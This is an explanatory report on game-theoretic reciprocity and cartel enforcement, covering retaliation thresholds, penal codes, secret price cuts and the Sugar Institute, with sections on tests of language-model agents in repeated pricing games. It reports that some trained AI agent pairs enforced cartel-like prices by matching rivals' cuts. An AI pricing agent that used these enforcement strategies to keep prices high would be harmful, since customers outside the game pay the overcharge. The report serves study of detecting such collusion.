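# Detection, retaliation and forgiveness: which parts of reciprocity AI game tests measure, and which a cartel needs

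## What are detection, retaliation, forgiveness and collusive capacity?

In game theory, reciprocity means basing one's moves on what a partner did earlier, by cooperating with a partner who cooperated and treating one who defected worse. It requires the same players to meet repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a player can then use the current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves, and so encourage cooperation later. Reciprocity has three parts. A player notices that its partner has defected (detection), punishes the partner for it (retaliation), and at some point goes back to cooperating (forgiveness).

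Political scientists and biologists have used reciprocity to explain how cooperation can arise among self-interested parties with no authority above them. Economists use it to explain cartels, which Levenstein and Suslow, in the reference article *cartels*, describe as associations of independent firms that restrict output or set prices. Most jurisdictions now ban them, so a cartel cannot ask a court to hold its members to their bargain, and the members have to keep one another in line. When they manage it, customers pay: Levenstein and Suslow cite a survey that puts the median overcharge at about 25 per cent. The subject has lately acquired an AI side. Researchers put language models through repeated games to see how they treat a partner that cheats, and agents built on such models are beginning to set prices for firms, as Tran and Yu (2026) note in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*

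### The pricing game

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version used in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns a player more points, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

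Among Axelrod's everyday examples, next to dinner invitations and leaks to journalists, is a firm with one major competitor that charges high prices because it expects the competitor to do the same. That example turns easily into a game with profits. All later calculations use these figures, with firm A's profit first:

| | B keeps the high price | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the high price | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
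| A cuts | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

The low price in the bottom right corner is the Nash price, the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single period. Economists call any price above it supracompetitive. The 2 in the table could be any figure below 6 and still meet both conditions in Axelrod's definition of the dilemma. The four payoffs must come in the right order (14, 10, 6 and then the loser's share), and taking turns at undercutting must not beat steady cooperation. Real firms can cut a price by 2 per cent or by half, and the size of a cut will matter later, but two prices are enough for the definitions.

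Repetition alone does not keep the price high. Suppose both firms know that period 20 is the last. Neither has a reason to keep its price high in period 20, because it has no future profits to protect. Both therefore expect a price cut in period 20 whatever happens in period 19, so neither has a reason to keep its price high in period 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Axelrod points out that this reasoning fails when the players cannot tell which meeting will be their last, and most markets are like that.

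A firm in such a market has to compare profit now with profit later. Its discount factor, usually written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the high price for ever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ), which is 20 if δ is 0.5 and 100 if δ is 0.9. A high δ can mean patience or a good chance that the game will go on. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money and told them that each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. For a player who cares only about expected winnings, that works like a discount factor of 7/8. In the pricing game, a price cut brings an extra 4 today, and whether it is worth making depends on δ and on what the rival does next.

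The rival's next move depends on its strategy, a plan that covers every possible history of play. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, the first with fourteen entries and the second with sixty-two, and was the simplest program in the first. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a pricing version of grim trigger in which a firm starts at the high price, stays there as long as no firm has ever gone below it, and otherwise drops to the competitive level.

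### What an observer would have to see

Detection means telling, from the available signals, whether a partner has defected. In the textbook game this takes no skill, because each player sees the other's move. Axelrod assumes that players recognise one another and remember their past dealings. Detection becomes difficult under imperfect monitoring, where players see only noisy signals of one another's actions. A firm that knows only its own sales cannot easily tell whether a drop came from a rival's secret discount or from weak demand. Fudenberg and colleagues created a milder form of this problem in the laboratory. In most of their sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and players saw what their partner had done but not whether the partner had meant it.

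To grade a player's detection, an observer has to know when cheating actually happened, then count both the cheating the player missed and the false alarms, when the player mistook bad luck for cheating. Neither count means much alone, because a firm that suspects its rival every month will never miss a price cut, but its suspicion is no help in telling when one has happened.

A player retaliates when it responds to a perceived defection by lowering the defector's later payoff, at a loss to itself. A player who always defects will also defect after its partner does, so an observer needs a comparison to identify retaliation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures reciprocity as an agent's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated minus its cooperation rate after its partner defected. A player who always defects scores zero, and a tit-for-tat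 player gets the highest possible score.

With a full range of prices, retaliation is harder to distinguish from self-interest. A firm that considers only this month's profit will often lower its price a little when its rival does, because its most profitable price has changed. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu studied, such a firm matches 29 to 44 per cent of the rival's cut without intending to punish it. The observer therefore has to look for a response beyond that baseline, and check whether the defector earns less than it would have by cooperating. Retaliation also lowers the punisher's own profit, since each firm makes 6 a period once both charge the Nash price, down from 10.

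Forgiveness is returning to cooperation after punishing a defection. An observer can identify it only after seeing a defection, then a punishment, then cooperation again.

### Leniency is something else

People also call a player "forgiving" for letting a defection pass. Fudenberg and colleagues called this slowness to punish "leniency" and used "forgiveness" only for willingness to resume cooperation after punishing. They made the distinction after many of their subjects reported giving a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. In this report, leniency means continuing to cooperate after a perceived defection instead of punishing it.

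Six rounds of the pricing game show the difference. Firm B cuts its price once, in round 3, and otherwise keeps it high. Firm A might respond in any of these ways:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | B's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm B | high | high | cut | high | high | high | |
| A is lenient | high | high | high | high | high | high | 64 |
| A punishes, then forgives (tit-for-tat) | high | high | high | cut | high | high | 56 |
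| A punishes and never forgives (grim trigger) | high | high | high | cut | cut | cut | 40 |

Had B never cut, it would have made 60. Against a lenient A the cut therefore paid, by 4. Against tit-for-tat it lost 4, even though A was back at the high price by round 5. Leniency and forgiveness both look like good nature, and in this example they have opposite effects on whether cheating was worthwhile. (Ignoring the discount factor makes the sums easier. With these figures the tit-for-tat result holds as long as δ is above one half.)

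Firm B in the table follows a script that keeps it at the high price while A undercuts it, so A profits from its own punishments. A rival free to respond would also cut its price, and each further round of punishment would then cost A 4. The lenient row fits more than one strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues list tit-for-2-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row and resumes cooperation when the partner does. They also list a lenient version of grim trigger, which waits for two bad rounds in a row and then never cooperates again. Both would produce the same six moves here, so A's response to one isolated cut shows that it is lenient but not whether it forgives. If prices were hidden, the row would also fit a firm that had not noticed the cut.

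Leniency and forgiveness also differed in the human data, where noise raised leniency much more than forgiveness. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects showed leniency by cooperating in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. They showed forgiveness by resuming cooperation in 18 to 33 per cent of the rounds that followed a breakdown of cooperation, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without noise.

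Researchers who test AI agents often use these words differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) defines "forgiveness" as the probability that a model cooperates in the round after its opponent defected, which this report calls leniency.

### High prices and enforced prices

Economists distinguish collusion, which is a kind of conduct, from supracompetitive prices, which are an outcome. Anyone who knows the Nash price can identify a supracompetitive price from a price list, but that doesn't establish collusion. Harrington writes that collusion "is not the same as charging supracompetitive prices", and gives the example of firms that get prices above the competitive level by lobbying the government for a price floor, without colluding. On his definition, high prices are collusive when firms use strategies that reward a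 rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for undercutting. He adds that the punishment must be severe enough to outweigh the temptation to cut prices, and credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punishers' own interest. How severe it must be depends on δ.

Suppose two firms in the pricing game use software that posts the high price every period, no matter what the other firm does. Each earns 10 per period. Two firms that both use grim trigger also earn 10 each, and the two markets have identical price records as long as nobody cuts. But a firm that starts cutting against the fixed software makes 14 in every period from then on, while a firm that cuts against grim trigger makes 14 once and at most 6 per period after that. Only the grim-trigger firms are enforcing the high price, and their price record doesn't show this unless one of them cuts.

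Many studies of pricing algorithms nevertheless report outcomes. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses a "Collusion Index" that runs from 0 per cent at the one-period Nash equilibrium to 100 per cent at the monopoly outcome. Both imagined markets would score the same on this index. The paper's experiments produced no evidence of credible threats among the pretrained agents.

Enforcement shows only when somebody cuts a price, so in a forced-deviation test the experimenter makes one agent cut its price and measures how its rival responds. Tran and Yu run the test on copies of a simulated market, with the cut in only one copy, so that any difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the cut. They trained language models in different ways and found pairs that earned the same cartel-like profits, about one and a half times the Nash level. In one kind of pair, the rival did not respond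 to a 10 per cent cut, and the cut was profitable. In the other, the rival matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that could enforce its prices in this way.

Collusive capacity is an agent's ability to take part in keeping prices above the competitive level by making price cuts unprofitable for its rivals. No agent can collude alone. As Harrington observes, a collusive strategy serves a firm's interests only when the firm believes that the others have adopted one too.

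These definitions do not distinguish good reciprocity from bad. Axelrod's senators who trade votes and his firm with high prices follow the same rule. The difference is that the firm's high prices harm customers, who are not players in the game. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call collusion "cooperative behavior that is undesired" and say that telling it apart from beneficial cooperation is an open problem in the field. An AI agent that does well on a test of cooperation might therefore also do well in a cartel. Whether it would depends on which of the three parts a cartel needs, with prices visible or hidden, and on which of them researchers measure when AI agents play repeated games.

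## How strong must retaliation be when every price is visible?

A firm that cuts its price in the pricing game earns 14 that period instead of 10. Its rival can deter the cut only by making the firm expect to lose at least as much later. The size of that loss depends on how soon the punishment starts, how long it lasts, how low prices fall and how likely the rival is to punish at all. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, analysed the simplest threat, which is that after any cut all the firms charge the Nash price for ever. ("Supergame" is an older word for a repeated game.)

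### Friedman's condition

Suppose both firms play grim trigger, each can see the other's price, and firm B is thinking about a cut. If B never cuts, it earns 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − δ). If it cuts, it earns 14 now. From the next period on A charges the low price, B can do no better than charge it too, and B earns 6 a period for ever. That is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). B has no reason to cut as long as

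10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ and this becomes 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ, so δ has to be at least 0.5.

For other profit figures, write C for the profit when both cooperate, D for the profit from defecting and N for the profit at the Nash price. The condition is then δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), which is easier to meet when N is low. If price competition left each firm with 4 instead of 6, a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough. Firms that would face fierce competition without a cartel therefore have a stronger threat for holding one together.

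The number of firms also matters. Levenstein and Suslow, in *cartels*, give a version of the condition in which a cheat takes the whole cartel's profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. If n firms share the profit equally, this becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 0.5 for two firms and about 0.93 for fourteen.

Friedman's firms would see any cheating at once and retaliate, so nobody cheats and, as Levenstein and Suslow point out, no price war ever happens. Grim trigger's complete lack of forgiveness therefore never reduces the cartel's profits. The threat is also credible. Modica (2025) proves in *notes for repeated games* that playing the one-period Nash equilibrium in every period is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, so once a price war has begun, neither firm can gain by being the only one to leave it.

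### Shorter, later and less certain punishments

Real firms may not want to fight forever. Suppose that after a cut both firms charge the Nash price for a fixed number of periods, then return to the high price together. Each of those periods costs the cheat 4 before discounting. A one-period price war therefore costs it 4δ, which is less than the 4 it gains from the cut for any δ below 1, so it never deters. A two-period war costs 4δ + 4δ², which matches the gain when δ is about 0.618.

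Delay weakens the threat much more than a short price war does. Suppose A checks B's prices so rarely that B can cheat for three periods before A reacts with grim trigger. B gains 4 in each of those periods and loses 4 in every later one. The condition reduces to δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.794.

| What follows a price cut | Smallest discount factor that deters it |
|---|---|
| 1 period at the Nash price | none below 1 |
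| 2 periods at the Nash price | 0.618 |
| 3 periods at the Nash price | 0.544 |
| The Nash price for ever | 0.5 |
| The Nash price for ever, but only after 3 periods of cheating | 0.794 |

For a lag of k periods the condition is δᵏ ≥ 0.5. If firms set prices monthly and take a year to notice a cut, they need a monthly discount factor of 0.944. It also works in the other direction. What counts is the weight a firm gives to profit after its rival has had time to react, and a firm whose rival reacts within the hour gives that profit nearly full weight, however impatient its owners are. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, name quick reaction as one of two properties of pricing software that help firms collude. (The other is commitment, which matters for tit-for-tat below.)

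Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter a price cut. A three-period price war costs a patient firm that cheats (δ = 0.95) 4 × (0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.857), or about 10.8. To outweigh a gain of 4, the war has to follow at least 37 per cent of cuts. A permanent price war costs the firm 76, so it needs to follow only one cut in nineteen.

So a firm can leave most price cuts unpunished and still deter them, provided its rival cannot predict which ones it will punish. In the six-round example, firm B profited from A's leniency because A was certain to be lenient. A few unpunished defections therefore don't show that a player poses no threat.

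### Punishments worse than competition

Firms with a discount factor below 0.5 cannot sustain the high price by threatening permanent competition, but they might by threatening something worse. The economist Dilip Abreu argued in 1986 that the severity of the punishment firms can credibly threaten limits collusion. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes his main results, including a proof that the best simple two-phase punishment is harsher than a return to the one-period equilibrium.

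The two-price game has no room for such a punishment, because a firm that charges the low price earns at least 6 whatever its rival does. Adding a third price, below cost, makes room for one. If both firms charge the below-cost price, each loses 2. If only one does, the other's best reply is the old low price, which earns it 1. The firms can then respond to any price cut by both charging the below-cost price for one period and then returning to the high price. If either firm fails to charge the below-cost price during the punishment, they start the punishment again.

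A firm that cuts its price gains 4 today but gets −2 instead of 10 tomorrow, a loss of 12. The cut doesn't pay if 12δ is at least 4, so a discount factor δ of one third is enough to deter it. One period of this punishment therefore deters some firms that a hundred years at the Nash price would not.

But the victim of the cut, which did nothing wrong, also has to sell below cost. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, notes that holding one player's payoff very low may also hurt the others, who then need their own incentive to punish. The rule here provides one. A firm that skips the punishment earns 1 instead of −2, a gain of 3, but it then has to go through the punishment in the next period instead of earning 10. That again costs it 12, so it prefers to take part whenever δ is at least 0.25. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same reason: firms carry out punishments that hurt themselves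 because failing to do so would prolong the punishment and delay the reward that follows.

Economists call this pattern stick and carrot. The carrot is the return to the high price, which is forgiveness in the sense used here. Neither firm would accept the losses without it, so forgiveness is part of what makes the threat of a punishment harsher than competition believable. A cartel that relies on grim trigger needs no forgiveness when prices are visible.

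Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalised the idea. Each player has a worst equilibrium, the one that gives it the lowest payoff. Abreu called the set of these an optimal penal code and proved that players can sustain any equilibrium path by threatening each deviator with its own worst equilibrium. Two firms need only three plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each firm. If a firm deviates from its own punishment, the punishment starts again.

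The firms also don't need to match the punishment to the size of the price cut. A firm that cuts its price by 2 per cent faces the same response as one that halves it, so a threat that deters the most profitable cut deters all the others.

These threats are weak because both firms lose money during a price war and would gain by agreeing to end it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that threats of punishment may be implausible when punishing one player hurts the others. They show that in many games the prospect of such talks strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. Grim trigger has the same problem, since two firms earning 6 each could agree to earn 10 each. Levenstein and Suslow report that successful cartels often use another kind of punishment, imposing penalties on members that exceed their quotas or making them compensate the rest.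 A firm that is owed compensation has much less reason to waive the punishment than one that is losing money in a price war.

### Is tit-for-tat a credible threat?

Tit-for-tat punishes a single price cut for only one period, but it can deter cuts that one period with both firms at the Nash price cannot. The firm that cut its price earns 2 in the punishment period under tit-for-tat, compared with 6 if both firms charge the Nash price. As in the six-round example, the cut does not pay if δ is at least 0.5.

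Would the rival really carry the punishment out? Suppose both firms play tit-for-tat, B has just cut, and A must now decide. B will copy A's last move and return to the high price. If A cuts, A earns 14, but B then answers the punishment with a cut of its own, and the two take turns undercutting each other for ever. A's profits run 14, 2, 14, 2 and so on. If A lets the cut pass, both earn 10 from now on. Punishing is the better choice only if

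(14 + 2δ)/(1 − δ²) ≥ 10/(1 − δ),

and that holds only when δ is 0.5 or less. At a discount factor of 0.9, punishing is worth about 83 to A and letting the cut pass is worth 100.

The threat therefore deters B only if δ is at least 0.5, and A wants to carry it out only if δ is at most 0.5. Except at exactly 0.5, tit-for-tat is not a credible threat in this game. A patient firm that reconsiders after the cut will be lenient, and a rival that foresees this will cut. (Tit-for-tat's tournament victories don't conflict with this. Axelrod's programs could not reconsider.)

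A seller may also be unable to change its pricing software, at least for a while. Lamba and Zhuk model two sellers who each choose an algorithm, a rule that sets the seller's price from the competitor's current price. The algorithms react to each other almost instantly, but a seller can replace its own only at random moments. In the version with two prices, a market where both sellers always charge the low price does not last. When one seller can revise, it can switch to tit-for-tat without losing profit, because tit-for-tat also charges the low price against a rival that always does. When the other seller can revise, its best choice is to play tit-for-tat as well and start from the high price. For two standard kinds of profit function, Lamba and Zhuk find that the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome.

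That result is much stronger than Friedman's, because permanent competition always remains an equilibrium in his model. But it depends on Lamba and Zhuk's restriction that sellers choose their algorithms based on the rival's current algorithm and ignore the history of both sellers' choices. Without this restriction, many more equilibria appear, some with collusion and some with conflict.

### Why some response is necessary

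Firms cannot hold the high price in equilibrium without a threat, as long as today's price affects the future only through rivals' reactions. Suppose that the price B charges today does not affect what its rivals do from the next period on. B's price then affects only its profit today, so B does best by charging its one-period best response, the price that earns it most this period given what the others charge. If the same is true of every firm, then in equilibrium every firm charges its one-period best response to the rest. This is the definition of the Nash price, so no supracompetitive price can be an equilibrium.

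Modica's proof that firms can always repeat the Nash equilibrium depends on the same step. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) describes a related limit, which is that players who ignore the future always play a one-period best response, whatever their rivals threaten.

The argument shows only that every firm that passes up a one-period gain must expect some rival to respond to a price cut, and must expect the response to cost it at least as much as the cut would bring. This requires detection, since a rival cannot respond to a price if it sees neither the price nor its effects. The argument does not require the rival to respond every time, to intend the response as punishment, or to forgive. The assumption about the future can also fail, for instance if customers who switch supplier tend to stay, because a price cut then has later effects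 of its own.

It also covers only equilibria. Two firms whose software always posts the high price, whatever the other does, are not in equilibrium, because either could gain 4 a period by cutting its price. The price still stays high as long as neither tries. Theory cannot rule that out, and whether AI agents behave this way is a question for experiments.

### The Sugar Institute

Cartels rarely leave minutes, but notes survive from meetings of the Sugar Institute, an American cartel. Fourteen firms with nearly all of the country's cane sugar refining capacity founded it in December 1927, and it ran until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Louis Placé, vice president of McCahan, a mid-size refiner in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930, for about six colleagues. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove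 and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to examine how a working cartel dealt with cheats.

The Institute required refiners to announce prices and terms openly, and banned quantity discounts, long-term contracts and dozens of other practices that could hide a price cut. It did not fix prices directly. The refiners' margin over variable cost rose from about 3 per cent of the price in 1925–27 to about 7 per cent in 1928. Genesove and Mullin estimate that the 1928 margin was roughly three quarters of a realistic monopoly level.

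Announced prices behaved much as the calculation about delay predicted. Price cuts took effect at once, and increases took effect only after a day. Customers bought about a month's sugar at a time, so when one refiner cut its price, they waited for the others to match it. The others always did, often within minutes, so no refiner could win the market with an open cut. Refiners cheated only on terms that rivals could not see. One refiner, Spreckels, used a secret discount to win a Detroit chain store from a competitor. It also overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers.

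Typically the Institute uncovered the violation and established who was at fault, the refiner confessed or blamed its broker, the practice stopped, and the matter ended there. When a refiner cheated openly or kept cheating, the others usually matched the violation in kind and degree. If one firm charged the cheap barge rate for rail freight, the others lowered their rail rates to the same level and changed nothing else. This does not look like Friedman's model or Abreu's, and Abreu had shown that the punishment does not need to fit the crime. The response approached a general breakdown only in the South, where refiners broke many rules at once. One member there threatened to have the whole code suspended in Texas so that refiners could "fight fire with fire".

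A refiner that retaliated on its own could draw criticism from the other members of the Institute. When Godchaux protested a competitor's violations by no longer letting the Institute audit its stocks, the other members called its position arbitrary and said it had no right to break rules in secret.

Genesove and Mullin interpret this as a choice between tolerating some cheating and punishing the innocent. Accusations were often wrong because refiners misread the rules, a barge failed to arrive, or an investigator misunderstood an invoice. The refiners preferred to tolerate some cheating, and kept massive retaliation for wholesale cheating. Genesove and Mullin add that price wars were awkward to run because brokers earned a commission on every sale, and a refiner could not easily tell them to obey the code one day, ignore it the next and return to it the day after.

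Genesove and Mullin doubt that renegotiation at the weekly meetings, the problem Farrell and Maskin worried about, explains why retaliation was so weak. They found no case in which a refiner withdrew a threat or bargained its way out of a punishment, and nobody at the Institute ever proposed meeting less often.

The weak retaliation in the record does little damage to the theory by itself. Patient firms can deter a price cut with a punishment that follows only some of the time, and these refiners did threaten serious punishment and in places carried it out. The cheating is the main problem for the theory, because in a model where everyone sees everything, a cartel exists only if the threat of punishment deters its members from cheating. Such a model can't explain a cartel whose members cheat.

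In older models, firms too impatient to hold the monopoly price simply agree on a lower one. Bernheim and Madsen (2014) offer an alternative in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*. Each firm in their model has a home market that it can serve at a lower cost than its rival. The cartel still aims for the monopoly price but also sets a price floor, openly or tacitly. Firms sometimes raid each other's markets at prices above the floor, and sometimes cut prices at home to prevent a raid. They don't punish these raids and price cuts, because they expect them, but they harshly punish a firm that steals business at or below the floor.

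The model fits the tolerance that Genesove and Mullin found and, like their account, includes a threshold below which a firm loses little by cheating. It fits the apologies less well. Refiners hid their cheating, and the Institute paid investigators to uncover it. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico had cited an early draft of the sugar study as support for a model in which a firm can openly cut its price without provoking a response. Genesove and Mullin objected that the refiners' cheating was secret and plainly breached the agreement.

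Cartel members often deviate, as they did in the Sugar Institute. Bernheim and Madsen cite a survey of 22 European Commission cartel rulings from 2000 to 2005, which classed nine cartels as "discordant", with frequent bargaining problems and deviations throughout, and only six as running smoothly. Members of the lysine cartel, which sold an additive for animal feed, complained for two years that actual prices in Europe were below target. They eventually blamed particular members for undercutting and briefly suspended sales to push the price back up, but there is no sign in the record that they punished anyone. Companies on trial for price fixing regularly offer such facts as proof that their cartel did not work. The sugar refiners could have made the same argument in years when their margins had more than doubled.

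## How well must firms detect cheating when prices are hidden?

The sugar refiners cheated on terms that their rivals could not see, and in many industries rivals cannot see prices either. A vitamin maker negotiates with each industrial buyer in private, and its list price may have little to do with what the buyer pays. The economist George Stigler explained in 1964 that a firm giving secret discounts takes customers from its cartel partners, who have to infer the discounts from sales figures that also change for reasons other than cheating. According to Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), many economists followed Stigler in thinking that secret price cutting would eventually destroy any cartel.

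Whether it does depends on how good the inference is, and a small model makes that exact.

### A limit on what the cartel can earn

Take the pricing game and hide the prices. At the end of each period both firms see the same signal, good or bad. A bad signal might be a fall in sales beyond some agreed size. It comes with probability p if both firms kept the high price, and with a higher probability q if one of them cut. The likelihood ratio L = q/p is how many times more probable a bad signal is when someone has cheated than when nobody has. The signal does not show who cheated, so any punishment falls on both firms. (The profits of 10, 14, 6 and 2 are now averages. A firm's actual profit varies with demand and contains no more information than the signal.)

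Let W be the future profit that each firm loses when a punishment starts, valued at the start of the next period. A firm that cheats gains g = 4 today and raises the probability of a punishment from p to q. The threat deters it if

δ(q − p)W ≥ g.

Honest firms pay for this threat as well. Even when nobody cheats, a bad signal comes with probability p, which costs each firm δpW per period on average. The first condition means that δW must be at least g/(q − p), so the cost to honest firms must be at least pg/(q − p), and that equals g/(L − 1). With C for the profit when both cooperate, each firm's average profit can therefore be no higher than

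C − g/(L − 1).

The result goes back to Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, who published it in 1991.

Suppose p is 0.05 and q is 0.5. Then L is 10, and the firms can average at most 10 − 4/9 = 9.56. If L is 2, the limit is 10 − 4 = 6, which they could earn at the Nash price without a cartel. So at a likelihood ratio of 2 or less, the firms can't sustain this collusion, however patient they are. In other games the cutoff is 1 + g/(C − N), where N is the profit at the Nash price. The cutoff rises with the gain from cheating, g, and falls with the gain from colluding, C − N.

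The limit does not depend on the discount factor or the severity of the punishment. Patient firms can fight less often, as they can when prices are visible. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two firms reach 9.56 by using a lottery, whose result both can see, to start a permanent price war after 28 per cent of bad signals. If nobody cheats, a war starts after about 72 periods on average.

If the threat of punishment works, neither firm cheats, so every bad signal is a false alarm, and both firms know it. They still have to carry out the punishment, because a firm that expected its rival to excuse bad signals would start cutting prices. Green and Porter built their 1984 theory of temporary price wars on this logic. Detection still matters in this model because a firm considering a price cut knows how much the cut would raise the chance of punishment.

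### Misses and false alarms

The next table shows how the two kinds of error affect the cartel. The last column gives the smallest discount factor at which the threat of a permanent price war deters cheating, which is 1/(1 + q − 2p).

| Bad signal if someone cheats (q) | Bad signal if nobody cheats (p) | Likelihood ratio | Highest average profit | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 10 | 0.5 |
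| 0.1 | 0 | infinite | 10 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.56 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.56 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 8 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 6 | none |

Patient firms that never raise a false alarm can miss nine price cuts in ten and still earn the full profit of 10. False alarms cost money in every period, however patient the firms are. Once there are some false alarms, missed price cuts also reduce profit, because they lower the ratio of q, the chance of detecting a price cut, to p, the chance of a false alarm. With p at 0.05, a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the cost of policing the cartel from 0.44 to 1 per period, and at a q of 0.1 the firms can't sustain the cartel.

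Two of the rows show that collusion depends on the false-alarm rate as well as on the share of cheating that firms catch. Firms that catch 90 per cent of cheating but have a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent cannot collude at all, while firms that catch only 10 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, can earn nearly the monopoly profit.

Cartels with more members can tolerate fewer false alarms about cheating. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, analyze a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller and picks at random if prices are equal. The firms agree to end the cartel if one of them ever makes all the sales. A firm that cheats by undercutting the others always makes all the sales, so cheating is always detected. But an honest firm may also win every customer by chance, and if that is too likely, the cartel cannot work. With two firms,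 the probability of this false alarm must be below one half, even if the firms are infinitely patient. With ten firms, it must be below one tenth, because a cheat gains the sales of nine partners and is harder to deter.

Cheating is easier to detect when there are more buyers. With two firms and two buyers, one firm wins both by luck half the time, which is too often for that result to be good evidence of cheating. With ten buyers, one firm wins all of them by luck about once in 512 periods. A market with a few large customers therefore gives much poorer evidence than one with many small ones, at least where buyers choose independently.

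In a market with very many firms, a single firm's price cut may hardly show. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) study games in which no player's action can change the probability of any signal by more than a small amount. This condition comes from differential privacy, a concept in computer science that limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. They prove that, for a fixed discount factor, players in such games always stay close to a one-period equilibrium, so the threat of future punishment has almost no effect.

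### Students under noise

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested this kind of limit on 240 Ohio State University undergraduates. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 9 in 10 chance of another round. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator 15. Players did not see each other's moves, and they learned their own payoffs only when the game ended. After each round both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the noise around those averages. They also ran two control treatments, one with a new partner every round and one without the shared number.

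The temptation to defect is 3 points and the gain from cooperation is 9, so players need only a likelihood ratio above 1.33. In the table, mutual defection is 0 and full cooperation is 1. The ratios are the best that players could get by choosing the cutoff between good and bad numbers. Putting them into the formula gives the same maximum as Aoyagi and Fréchette's own calculation.

| Treatment | Best likelihood ratio | Theoretical maximum | Observed average |
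|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | infinite | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low noise | 7.4 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Medium noise | 1.65 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High noise | 1.22 | 0 | 0.467 |
| New partner every round | – | 0 | 0.418 |
| No signal | 1 | 0 | 0.270 |

Payoffs fell as noise rose, and each step of the decline from no noise to high noise was statistically significant. With experience, players cooperated more in the three treatments where theory allows cooperation and less in the others. By the last game, 85 per cent of first moves were cooperative in those three treatments, compared with 41 per cent in the others.

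The levels of cooperation fit the theory much less well. With medium noise, players earned clearly more than the theoretical maximum. With high noise, they earned nearly half of the gain from cooperation, although the theoretical maximum was zero. They did about as well as high-noise players who changed partners every round and so could not have been responding to any threat. Aoyagi and Fréchette had also chosen payoffs that favour cooperation. So the formula gives the most cooperation that players can enforce, and people may cooperate well beyond that, at least for a while and for earnings of 20 to 37 dollars. Similarly, prices can be high without being enforced.

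When players could see a noisy signal, the strategy that best fit their choices in all but one treatment was to cooperate if the latest signal was above a single cutoff. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) later found that players cooperated with perfect signals, noisy shared signals and noisy private ones. Their strategies were more complex under noise and, as in the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, more lenient.

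### Punishing only the suspect

The limit of C − g/(L − 1) applies only when a bad signal leads to punishment for every firm. Joint punishment can work even less well than the earlier examples suggest, because firms can choose to cheat by very little. In the general model of Harrington and Skrzypacz, prices are secret but all firms see one another's sales. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either has more than 70 per cent of the market. A firm that cuts its price slightly is more likely to pass 70 per cent, but its rival is less likely to, and the two effects cancel.

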